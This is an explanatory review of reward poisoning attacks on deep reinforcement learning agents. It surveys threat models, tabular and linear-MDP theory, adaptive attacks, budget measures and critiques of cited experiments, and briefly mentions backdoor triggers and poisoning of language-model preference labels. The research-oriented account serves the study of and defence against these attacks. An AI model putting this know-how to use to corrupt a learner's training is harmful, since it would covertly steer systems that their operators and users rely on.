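# Reward poisoning attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

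## How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns, and where an attacker can interfere

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring in more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, as in agents that play video games or control simulated robots. In a reward poisoning attack, an attacker changes the rewards during training so that the agent learns the wrong behaviour.

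*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) uses a recommender system as an example. The agent recommends an item to a user, and a click counts as reward. An attacker can feed the agent false rewards by blocking real clicks before they reach it or by generating fake ones. Even if its code is sound, the agent will then learn to recommend the wrong items.

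### Learning from reward

CartPole is a small balancing task with all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The rules come from *Cart Pole* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, a widely used software library of reinforcement learning tasks. At each step, the agent sees the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it earns a reward of +1. An attempt, called an episode, ends when the pole tips past 12 degrees, when the cart runs off the edge of the display, or after 500 steps, so the maximum score is 500.

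Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, sets out the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for how likely each next state is, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

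$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than about 100 steps away carry little weight. The discounted return from the first step of a CartPole episode is about 39.5 if the episode lasts 50 steps, and about 99.3 if it is perfect.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state $s$ is the agent's expected return from that state when it follows its policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in that state and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better that action is than the policy's average choice. When the pole leans right, pushing the cart right brings it back under the pole, so pushing right has a positive advantage and pushing left has a negative one.

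### Where the reward enters the update

A policy-gradient method improves the policy directly. The agent acts for a while with its current policy and records the states, actions and rewards; such a record is a rollout. It then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ once, and this change is an update. The direction of the update is an estimate of

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(G_t - V(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

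where $J$ is the expected return. The first factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The bracket is an estimate of the advantage, and it sets the sign and size of the move. Actions that did better than expected become more probable, and the others less.

Rewards appear only in the bracket, directly in $G_t$ and indirectly in $V$, which the learner estimates from past returns. The formula includes no check that a reward came from the environment. Because $G_t$ sums the rewards that follow an action, altering one reward changes the credit for the action just before it and for every earlier action in the episode, with a smaller effect on actions further back.

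If an attacker subtracts 2 from the reward after each push to the right, the agent gets −1 for pushing right and still gets +1 for pushing left. Balancing the pole takes roughly as many pushes one way as the other, so a full 500-step episode totals about zero. An agent that pushes left until the pole falls over collects a few points, so it does better as measured by reward, the only measure it has.

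If the attacker instead subtracts 2 from every reward, the agent loses 1 point per step, and its best plan is to drop the pole as fast as possible. A change that treats all actions alike can therefore still reverse the task, provided the agent has some control over how long an episode lasts.

### The main learning algorithms

The plain policy-gradient update is noisy because returns vary a lot between episodes. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by adding a second network, the critic, which estimates $V$ while the policy serves as the actor. In the simplest form, the advantage estimate becomes $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the reward just received plus the change in predicted future return. A false reward affects the actor immediately through $r_t$ and again later through the critic's predictions, once the critic has learned from it. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a common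 version that collects rollouts from several copies of the environment in parallel.

According to Anzalone, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most widely used method of this family. To keep any single update from moving the policy too far, PPO compares the new probability of each recorded action with the old one and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the policy gave a push to the right a probability of 0.5 when it collected the data, the learner has no incentive on that batch to raise it above 0.6 or lower it below 0.4. The same holds for a poisoned batch, which suggests that an attacker on PPO usually has to work over many updates, although the policy can still overshoot the band because it limits only the incentive.

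Deep Q-learning works differently. The deep Q-network (DQN) learns the action values $Q(s,a)$ and has no separate policy network: the agent simply takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random action for the sake of exploration. Training pulls each estimate towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where the $Q$ on the right comes from an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every step. An attacker who lowers $r$ by 2 lowers the target by exactly 2. The error then travels backwards, since the estimate for this state feeds the target for the state before it.

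The two families also differ in how long they keep data. PPO, A2C and the plain policy gradient are on-policy, meaning they learn from rollouts of the current policy (or one very close to it) and then discard the data. DQN is off-policy. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and samples from them at random. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes old steps as leaving the buffer only when it is full. Actor-critic methods can be either on-policy or off-policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), its successor TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC) all use replay buffers and handle continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint.

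A false reward in an on-policy batch affects the gradient steps on that batch and then persists only in what the networks have learned from it. In a replay buffer, the same false reward may be sampled many times. Some DQN variants replay the steps with the largest prediction errors more often, and these should tend to include steps whose rewards an attacker has just changed.

### The test environments

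Experiments in this field reuse a small set of tasks. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, *Acrobot* and *Lunar Lander* pages describe three that are about as simple as CartPole. In MountainCar, the agent accelerates a car left or right to get it out of a valley and loses 1 point per step until the car reaches the flag on the hill. In Acrobot, the agent applies torque to the middle joint of a hanging two-link chain to swing the free end above a given height, and again loses 1 point per step. In LunarLander, the agent has four actions: it can fire one of three engines or do nothing. The reward is more detailed and depends on distance, speed, tilt and fuel, with 100 points added for a safe landing or subtracted for a crash.

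MuJoCo, a physics simulator, provides harder tasks with continuous actions. The Farama Foundation's list of these tasks includes HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional runner), Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Hopper (a single leg that hops forward using three torques). In Atari games, the agent sees only the pixels on the screen, usually from several frames at once because a single frame does not show which way things are moving.

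CartPole gives a positive reward at each step and MountainCar gives a negative one, so a crude attack that flips the sign of the reward affects them differently. In CartPole the agent learns to fail quickly, while in MountainCar it receives a positive reward for every step it spends in the valley.

### Where the attacker stands

In Gymnasium, the program passes the agent's action to the environment by calling `env.step(action)`, which returns an observation, a reward and a few flags, as Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* shows. An attacker who controls what passes through that call can alter the action before it reaches the environment, or the observation and the reward before they reach the agent. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a 2022 tutorial from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, identifies the same three points of interference in its general protocol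 for training-time attacks.

Sun and colleagues place the attacker slightly later, between the rollout and the update. The agent collects a batch with its current policy, and the attacker reads the batch and may change it before the learner updates on it. The new policy then collects the next batch, so poisoning one batch affects the data the attacker can poison next. This doesn't happen when an attacker tampers with a fixed training set before learning starts.

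An attacker who can change only the rewards cannot directly specify the agent's behaviour. Researchers at MPI-SWS contrast this with attacks on agents that learn by copying recorded actions, where the attacker only has to replace those actions with the desired ones. Most reinforcement learning agents instead use rewards to learn which actions to take, so the attacker has to make the desired behaviour yield the most reward.

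### What reward poisoning is not

Much research on attacking these agents concerns policies that have finished training. Their parameters are fixed, and the attacker feeds them misleading inputs. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker adds small errors to what a robot's controller observes, using only recordings of safe behaviour to choose the errors. Such attacks leave the policy unchanged, whereas reward poisoning changes the policy itself, so the damage remains after the attacker leaves.

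The distinction between training and deployment is less clear for agents that learn in context, because their behaviour adapts to recent experience that they receive as input, even though their parameters stay fixed. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies such agents under false rewards at test time.

An attacker can also change the environment's dynamics, the $P$ in the Markov decision process. In CartPole, the attacker might weaken the motor whenever it pushes right. The rewards remain accurate, and the agent correctly learns how to behave in the altered environment.

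A badly written reward function can produce the same behaviour as reward poisoning. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The learner receives only numbers, so it has no way to distinguish a design mistake from an attack. An investigator can do so by comparing the reward code with the rewards that reached the learner. A design mistake appears in the code itself, whereas after poisoning the code is correct but the rewards don't match it.

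### What attackers want, know and can touch

In a policy teaching attack, the attacker picks a target policy (a rule for choosing actions) in advance and tries to make the agent learn it. In a special case, the target policy behaves normally until a planted pattern, called a trigger, appears in the input. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only tries to lower the agent's true score.

The sources disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are harder. Sun and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks usually are, because an attacker who does not know the environment must first discover the worst behaviour and then teach it. Researchers at MPI-SWS point out that the attacker can instead flip the sign of every reward, so that the learner looks for the worst behaviour itself. Both are right under different assumptions. Flipping requires no knowledge of the environment, but it changes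 every nonzero reward. An attacker limited in how much or how often it may interfere has to know where interference does the most harm.

What the attacker knows varies just as much. The main combinations in this literature are these:

| Attacker | Environment | Learning algorithm | Learner's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | known | known | known |
| Open-loop (MPI-SWS) | known | unknown, but assumed competent | unknown |
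| White-box (Sun and colleagues) | unknown | known | known |
| Black-box (Sun and colleagues) | unknown | uses an update rule to predict the learner | unknown, estimated from rollouts |

The "black-box" attacker in the last row doesn't know the learner's parameters, but it sees every rollout and still needs a workable idea of how the learner learns. It predicts the effect of a poisoned batch by applying an update rule to its own estimate of the policy. Other authors define the term differently, so readers can tell little from the label alone about what an attacker knows.

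The strongest of these assumptions is that the attacker knows the environment. The theory for small environments mostly relies on it, because an attacker who can compute every advantage can also compute which rewards would reverse it. MPI-SWS describes how an attacker without this knowledge can give the agent coin-flip rewards at first, so that it explores widely, and learn the environment by watching. This takes time and makes the start of training conspicuous.

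Recent papers still vary widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) studies a wireless network controller and assumes an attacker who knows both the environment and the Q-learning algorithm, and who inverts or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) attacks a SAC controller in a similar setting, with an attacker who knows nothing about the environment except the rewards. But this attacker decides when to subtract small amounts from the reward based on how much the learner's critics disagree, which implies some access to the critics or a good approximation of them.

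An attacker's access is separate from its knowledge. In the recommender example, blocking or faking clicks falsifies the reward, raising a teenage user's recorded age falsifies the observation, and adding an extra item to the list of recommendations falsifies the action. An attacker may change the recorded action before the update, or may replace the action before the environment carries it out, in which case the agent attributes the result to the action it originally chose. Intercepting actions this way requires control over the running system, whereas faking clicks requires only a user account and time.

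### How the field now classifies these attacks

In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by what the attacker alters: the state, the reward, the action, or the model (the network's weights or structure). They count changes to the environment's dynamics as attacks on the state. Others treat these changes as a separate class. For example, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which concerns learning from human preferences, lists environment poisoning alongside reward and action poisoning. The survey's categories also overlap, since its description of environment manipulation includes altering the reward function.

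Wu and colleagues then tabulate 24 studies by stage (training or test), by the attacker's knowledge (white-box or black-box) and by what the attacker alters. Fourteen involve the state and only eight the reward. Five of those eight involve the reward alone. One of the five, ReLara, is a method for speeding up learning with extra rewards, not an attack. Two others alter fixed datasets, and one corrupts the human preference labels used to train a language model. Only the fifth, by Sarkar and colleagues, attacks the rewards of a deep agent as it learns, by delaying or withholding the rewards of a DQN agent playing Atari games.

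The table does not list the attacker's aim, so it doesn't show which studies tried to make the agent learn a target policy. It also omits Sun, Huo and Huang, who presented their method as the first practical way to poison policy-based deep reinforcement learning agents.

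## Why attacks on small environments do not carry over directly

Most of the theory of reward poisoning concerns environments small enough to list every state and action in a table. There, a short proof shows that an attacker who can change rewards by any amount can make the agent learn almost any target policy. But the proof relies on assumptions that mostly fail when the learner is a neural network.

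### The argument for tables

The standard version comes from Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. It has three premises:

1. The attacker knows the environment, meaning every reward and every transition probability.
2. The attacker computes the cheapest change to the rewards that makes the target policy better than every other policy by some margin $\varepsilon$.
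3. The learner finds the best policy of whatever environment it is in.

The learner therefore adopts the target policy. It learns correctly, but the attacker has changed the problem it is solving.

The second premise is easy to meet in a small environment. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to compare the target with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. An environment with 100 states and two actions has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies, but the target has only 100 neighbours. Finding the smallest change is then a convex optimisation problem that always has a solution, and their program took less than a second for 100 states.

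The third premise depends on the learner's regret, which is the gap between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the learner did earn. A low-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Under the altered rewards, every departure from the target adds to regret, so a low-regret learner rarely departs from it, and the attack works faster on better learners.

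If the attacker leaves the rewards of the target actions alone, it pays only when the learner departs from the target, so its average cost per step also shrinks towards zero. The cheapest attack of this kind has a closed form, which Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, give for discounted rewards. The penalty to subtract from an unwanted action $a$ in state $s$ is

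$$\Delta(s,a) = \max\left(0,\; Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\pi_\dagger}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\dagger$ is the target policy. The first two terms are the advantage of the unwanted action under the target policy, which the attacker has to cancel. The last term provides the margin. In it, $\mu(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in $s$ if it takes $a$ there and follows the target everywhere else.

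Rakhsha and colleagues tested the argument on an environment with four states and two actions. The learner used UCRL, an algorithm with a proven regret bound, and the attacker did not know which algorithm the learner used. In results averaged over 20 runs, the learner came to follow the target while the attacker's average cost fell towards zero.

### What the penalty costs in a two-state example

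Suppose an agent in state A can "wait", which leaves it in A, or "go", which takes it to state B. Both actions give a reward of 0. Once in B, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The attacker wants the agent to wait.

Under this target policy, A is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The agent reaches B one step after choosing "go", so "go" is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The penalty on "go" must therefore exceed 9, nine times the largest reward in the environment. With a discount factor of 0.99, B is worth 100 and "go" is worth 99, so the penalty must exceed 99.

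The penalty is large because a single subtraction has to outweigh all the reward that follows. If half the episodes start in each state, a margin of 0.1 raises the penalty to 11 at the lower discount factor and 119 at the higher one. Some episodes have to start in B because the proof assumes that every policy visits every state. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes this as a standard assumption, made so that the attacker's problem has a solution.

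An attacker willing to alter the target action's reward needs much smaller changes. At a discount factor of 0.9, rewarding each "wait" with slightly more than 0.9 is enough, because waiting forever is then worth more than 9. Raising the reward for "wait" while lowering the rewards for "go" and in B reduces each change to just over 0.45. But the attacker then has to alter rewards at every step for as long as the agent obeys. Simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues showed the same trade-off. Attacks that could alter any reward needed smaller changes, but against a learning agent the total amount of change kept rising in proportion to time.

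### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

All the attacks described so far use an altered reward function that the attacker fixes in advance. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) call such attacks non-adaptive in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, because the change to a reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. In an adaptive attack, the change also depends on the learner's current internal state, which for a tabular Q-learner is its table of action values.

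The main example is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, so the best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent to follow this policy everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should keep moving left into the wall. Getting the agent to that state is difficult. The agent picks a random action a tenth of the time, so once it has learned to move right, it moves left with a probability of only 0.05 per step. The expected time to reach the left end grows exponentially with the length of the row, and a non-adaptive attack may take that long.

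The adaptive attack first makes moving left attractive, which draws the agent to the left end. It teaches the target action there and then works back through the other states. Zhang and colleagues proved that in grid-like environments this takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. The proof assumes the attacker cares about only a few states and can make large changes to the rewards.

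In the five-state row, the hand-built adaptive attack, with a per-step limit of 1 on reward changes, left the learner off target for about 30 of 100,000 steps. The hand-built non-adaptive attack, with a limit of 0.2, left it off target for about 9,430. These numbers are not directly comparable because the limits differ. However, the adaptive attacks' advantage does depend on large reward changes, since at a limit of 0.1 the best of them did no better than non-adaptive ones.

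They also proved that sufficiently small changes can never make the learner adopt the target policy, regardless of when the attacker makes them. Changes of at most $c$ per step can shift the learner's action values by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run, which may not be enough to reverse a preference between actions. For the five-state row, no attack can keep the learner on the target policy if the per-step limit is below 0.0069, and a non-adaptive attack is certain to work if it is above 0.132. For states A and B with a discount factor of 0.9, the same formulas give 0.045 and 0.855. The 0.45 calculated above falls between these two values, where the theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed.

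In most of this work, only the attacker used a deep network. Zhang and colleagues used TD3 to train a network to choose how much to change the reward, given the victim's latest step and entire Q-table. The victims were tabular Q-learners on rows of states and a 10 × 10 grid. When trained from scratch, the attacking network failed in all four tests to make the victim learn every target action. It did much better when it started from the hand-built adaptive attack and was trained to improve on it. For one target policy on the grid, this cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to 500.

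An appendix describes one exception, in which the victim was a DQN playing CartPole. Zhang and colleagues first trained it to balance the pole for the full 200 steps of an episode, then let the attacker alter its rewards as training continued. The untargeted attack lowered the score much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward. But they had frozen every layer of the victim's network except the last, to keep the attacker's input small. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can spoil part of a trained network, but not whether an attacker can teach a chosen policy to a whole network trained from scratch.

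Freezing the layers also points to a practical problem with adaptive attacks. To follow what a tabular learner has learned, the attacker only has to track one number per state and action, but for a DQN it would have to track all the network's weights and the contents of the replay buffer. The cruder adaptive attack in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* only has to track whether the agent is doing well. That is enough to disrupt learning, but it gives the attacker little control over what the agent learns instead.

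### The premises applied to a neural network

To set the penalty on "go", the attacker had to know that it leads to B, which gives a reward of 1 forever. Nobody has a table of transition probabilities for an Atari game or for the users of a recommender system. Sun and colleagues list unknown dynamics as one of three difficulties in poisoning a deep agent as it learns. An attacker could explore the environment to learn its dynamics, but Sun and colleagues point out that this may cost too much, for instance in financial trading.

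The 2021 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues shows how to attack without this premise, though still in a tabular setting. The attacker faces many learners that take turns in the same environment, such as personal assistants that each learn separately. It uses the coin-flip rewards described earlier to make the early learners explore, then works out which environments fit the data and sets penalties large enough for all of those environments. The number of learners needed for exploration grows only with the logarithm of the total number of learners.

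However, this attack needs enough observations of every action in every state, and long horizons increase the number required. One term in the bound on this number grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that term by about 10,000. Later work has continued to study attackers that must learn how to attack from interaction, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists five such papers from 2021 to 2025.

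The number of states is a separate problem. Dividing each of CartPole's four state variables into 100 intervals gives 100 million states, and the attacker would need to penalize the unwanted action in every one. Attacking an agent that sees images from an Atari game would involve far more states. Rakhsha and colleagues left large and continuous environments to future work.

The definition of a successful attack also no longer works with infinitely many states. It requires the target policy to beat every other policy by a margin $\varepsilon$ in total score. But if the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, a policy that differs from the target in one state earns practically the same score. In the penalty formula, $\mu(s)$ approaches zero, so the penalty grows without limit. An attacker in a continuous environment therefore needs another goal, such as making the target action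 better by a fixed amount in each state.

The other two difficulties that Sun and colleagues list concern the training data. One is that the attacker must choose each change before the agent collects the later data that the change will affect.

The steps in the data also depend on one another, so a change that looks harmful may help the agent. Sun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to lower an agent's score. In some state, the attacker sees that one action gives a lower reward than the other and steers the agent towards it. But that action starts a path to a distant state with a much higher reward, which the agent might not have found by itself. The attacker could make the same mistake in the two-state example if "wait" gave a reward of 0.1, because "go" would look like the worse action even though it leads to B. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who changed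 the training data at random sometimes improved the agent's performance.

By their account, each earlier attack did not address at least one of the three difficulties. Rakhsha and colleagues assumed known dynamics, and Ma and colleagues (2019) attacked a learner that trains on a fixed batch of data. Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a deep network but ignored the effect of each action on later steps.

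The assumption that the learner finds the best policy is well supported in tabular settings. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) name several algorithms that provably meet their version of it, including UCRL2 and UCBVI. The extended version of their paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, adds classic Q-learning, measuring its performance by the number of suboptimal steps. Algorithms such as UCRL2 count how often they have tried each action in each state and return to the ones they have the least data on.

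PPO, A2C and DQN have no comparable guarantee when they train large networks, although attacks that train deep agents on an altered reward function commonly rely on the assumption that the learner is efficient. A deep agent may settle on a mediocre policy even when its rewards are accurate, and under attack it may settle on a policy that is neither the target nor the original best one. The proof then does not establish what the agent will do, even if the attacker has computed the penalties perfectly.

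A learner can also break this premise on purpose. In the defence by Banihashem and colleagues, the agent assumes that an attacker has changed its rewards as little as possible. This lets it narrow down what the true rewards might have been and choose the policy that does best in the worst remaining case. The researchers proved that, in finite environments, this policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the false rewards. The agent doesn't need to know the exact margin, because it can use an upper bound.

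### Linear environments, between tables and networks

A table stores a separate value for each state and action, so an attacker can lower one value without changing the others. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so a penalty in one state also changes the network's estimates in states it represents similarly. This saves the attacker work if the target policy takes the same action in all of those states, but if it takes different actions, the penalties interfere with one another.

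*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how shared weights affect an attacker in the simplest case, the linear Markov decision process. In this model, a list of numbers, called features, describes each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

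A one-step example shows how a linear environment can resist attack. Each action has a single feature, which is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the other. The reward is the feature multiplied by a weight whose true value is 1, so the rewards are 0.5 and 1. In a tabular environment, the attacker would lower the other action's reward. Here, leaving the target action's reward at 0.5 fixes the weight at 1, so the agent still estimates the other action's reward as 1.

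The attacker can report a false reward of 0 whenever the learner tries the other action. But each accurate reward for the target action moves the learner's estimate of the weight back towards 1. The learner then tries the other action again, so the attacker has to keep falsifying rewards for as long as training lasts.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turned this idea into a test. The attacker looks for a linear false reward function that makes the target action better than every alternative by some gap $\varepsilon$ in each state the target policy visits. The function must leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged, and its weights must stay within a size limit. Finding the largest gap is again a convex optimisation problem.

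If the largest gap is positive, the environment is vulnerable. An attack can then make any low-regret learner follow the target in nearly all episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the gap is zero or negative, the environment is robust, and the cost of a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This holds even for LSVI-UCB, which is a standard algorithm for linear environments and has no special defences.

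The test also applies to tabular environments. With a per-step limit instead of a limit on the weights, it reproduces Zhang and colleagues' threshold, above which a non-adaptive attack works. It also explains a counterexample by Rangi and colleagues (2022), a two-step tabular environment in which no attack can install the target with little manipulation. So even in a tabular environment, the attacker's success depends on whether the limit allows large enough penalties.

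The test assumes that the attacker knows the environment. A second version does not, so the attacker must estimate what it needs while steering the learner. This version has a weaker guarantee, which applies only to UCRL-type learners and to a set of states that the attacker has certified beforehand. A negative result also no longer proves that the environment is robust.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried their test on HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum, three control tasks often used in deep reinforcement learning. None is linear, so the researchers used CTRL, a deep learning method, to learn features that make each task approximately linear. To obtain target policies, they trained agents on modified rewards. The HalfCheetah target runs backwards, the MountainCar target climbs the opposite hill, and the Pendulum target holds the pendulum sideways instead of upright.

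Training CTRL involves chance, so different runs on the same task produced different features, some of which the test called vulnerable and others robust. The experimenters collected 100 cases of each kind per task and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged the outcome in two ways, by whether the attacker's total cost levelled off and by whether the learner's policy approached the target:

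| Task | Vulnerable cases: attack succeeded (by cost / by policy) | Robust cases: attack failed (by cost / by policy) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% / 98% | 92% / 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% / 97% | 95% / 93% |

The predictions were therefore mostly right, but the attack succeeded in up to 12% of the cases classified as robust by the test. The plotted results for HalfCheetah come from LSVI-UCB, a learner that the theory covers, not from PPO or DQN. They also measure the learner's closeness to the target by comparing network weights, although networks with different weights can behave alike.

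Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that their guarantee may not hold for the original non-linear task, although in their conclusion they describe the test as predicting attacks there. In their data, the same task came out as vulnerable with one set of learned features and robust with another, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a small amount of poisoning is enough for an attack to succeed. An ordinary deep agent keeps changing its features as it trains, so a test on one fixed set cannot determine whether that agent is vulnerable.

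## What counts as a limited attack

Researchers who poison deep agents nearly always describe their attacks as limited, but they limit different things, and even the symbol C has three meanings. Sun and colleagues use C for the number of updates the attacker may poison. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) uses it for the number of training steps with a false reward. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) uses it for the total change to rewards, as do Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues. A budget of 100 could therefore mean 100 poisoned updates, 100 false rewards or 100 points of reward.

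### Six measures and how they convert

Suppose training lasts $T$ steps and $K$ updates, and the attacker changes the reward at step $t$ by $\delta_t$, which is zero when it leaves the reward alone. The main measures are then:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Per-step limit B | largest $\lvert\delta_t\rvert$ at any step |
| Share of steps corrupted | number of steps with $\delta_t \neq 0$, divided by $T$ |
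| Average perturbation | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lvert\delta_t\rvert$ |
| Per-episode limit E | largest $\sum_t \lvert\delta_t\rvert$ allowed within one episode |
| Share of updates poisoned | number of altered batches, divided by $K$ |
| Attack power | largest $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \delta_t^2}$ allowed in a batch of $n$ rewards |

If every change has the same size, the average perturbation is that size times the share of steps corrupted. For example, subtracting 42 from 1% of the rewards gives an average perturbation of 0.42. The same attack can look large or small depending on whether a researcher reports only the size of each change or only the average.

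The share of rewards an attacker changes also depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. Xu and Singh subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target action. With discrete actions, that distance is 0 or 1, so the share of steps the attacker corrupts equals the average action distance. With continuous actions, the agent almost never matches the target exactly, so the attacker changes nearly every reward, though often by a small amount.

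Some papers use looser limits. In *When Critics Disagree*, the budget is the probability that the attacker acts at a step it considers suitable. If a fifth of steps are suitable and the probability is 0.5, the attacker corrupts 10% of steps. The attacker in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* may corrupt a fixed fraction of steps, but its limit on the size of the corruption is soft. It may exceed that limit if the damage outweighs the penalty for doing so.

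### Limits compared with natural rewards

A reward change of 5 is enormous in one task and trivial in another, so Xu and colleagues took each task's reward range into account when choosing their limits. They calculated a natural range per step by dividing the gap between the best and worst expected episode scores by the maximum episode length. One of the tasks, Swimmer, simulates a jointed body swimming in MuJoCo.

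| Task | Natural range per step | Per-step limit B | Natural range per episode | Per-episode limit E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 1.2 | 4 | 1,200 | 800 |
| MountainCar | 0.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 200 |
| Acrobot | 0.8 | 4 | 400 | 500 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 42 | 12,000 | 6,300 |
| Hopper | 4 | 25 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 25 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Swimmer | 0.12 | 0.8 | 120 | 80 |

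In HalfCheetah, the attacker could change a single reward by up to B = 42, while a good policy earns about 12 per step. In Hopper, B is about 25 and a good policy earns about 4 per step. Across the eight tasks, B is between 3.3 and 6.7 times the natural range per step. Xu and colleagues chose these large values because, they argue, there might be no attack that affects learning with a smaller B. They kept the share of corrupted steps small, varying it between 0.5% and 20%. At 1%, the average perturbation in HalfCheetah is 0.42 per step, or 3.5% of what a good policy earns.

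They also say that they kept E below the natural range per episode, so that the attacker could never change an episode's score by more than the gap between the best and worst policies. But the values of E they report exceed that range in MountainCar and Acrobot and equal it in CartPole. They report that the exact value of E made little difference in MountainCar and Acrobot as long as it exceeded the natural range, so it is unclear how well the attacks work in those two environments when E is below it.

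The per-episode limit also restricts the attacker less when episodes end early. In Hopper, E allows 100 changes of the maximum size, enough for a tenth of the steps in a full 1,000-step episode. But early in training the agent may fall within 100 steps, and then the attacker can change every reward in the episode.

### What the targeted attack costs

Xu and Singh define column C in their targeted attack results as the total perturbation, but the numbers cannot be totals. In Acrobot with a random target, C is 0.10, yet each penalty is 5, so a single penalty would exceed it.

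All twelve entries equal the penalty multiplied by the average action distance. For Walker2d with a medium target, for example, the penalty is 30 and the distance is 0.33, which gives the printed 9.9. The attack subtracts the penalty times the distance at each step, so each entry is the average perturbation per training step. Over the 600,000 steps that Xu and colleagues used for Walker2d, 9.9 per step adds up to about 5.9 million.

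The random targets below are randomly generated policies. The expert targets are the best policies an efficient learner finds, and the medium targets score about halfway between the two.

| Task | Penalty Δ | Average perturbation: random target | Medium target | Expert target | Natural reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −1 |
| CartPole | 5 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1 |
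| Hopper | 20 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 | about 4 for a good policy |
| Walker2d | 30 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | about 5 for a good policy |

In *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) describe the attack budgets in their experiments as very limited. The budget is small for the random target in Acrobot, where the attacker changes 2% of rewards and the average perturbation is a tenth of the natural reward. But for the medium and expert targets in Walker2d, the attacker removes about twice as much reward per step as a good policy earns, which is hard to describe as limited.

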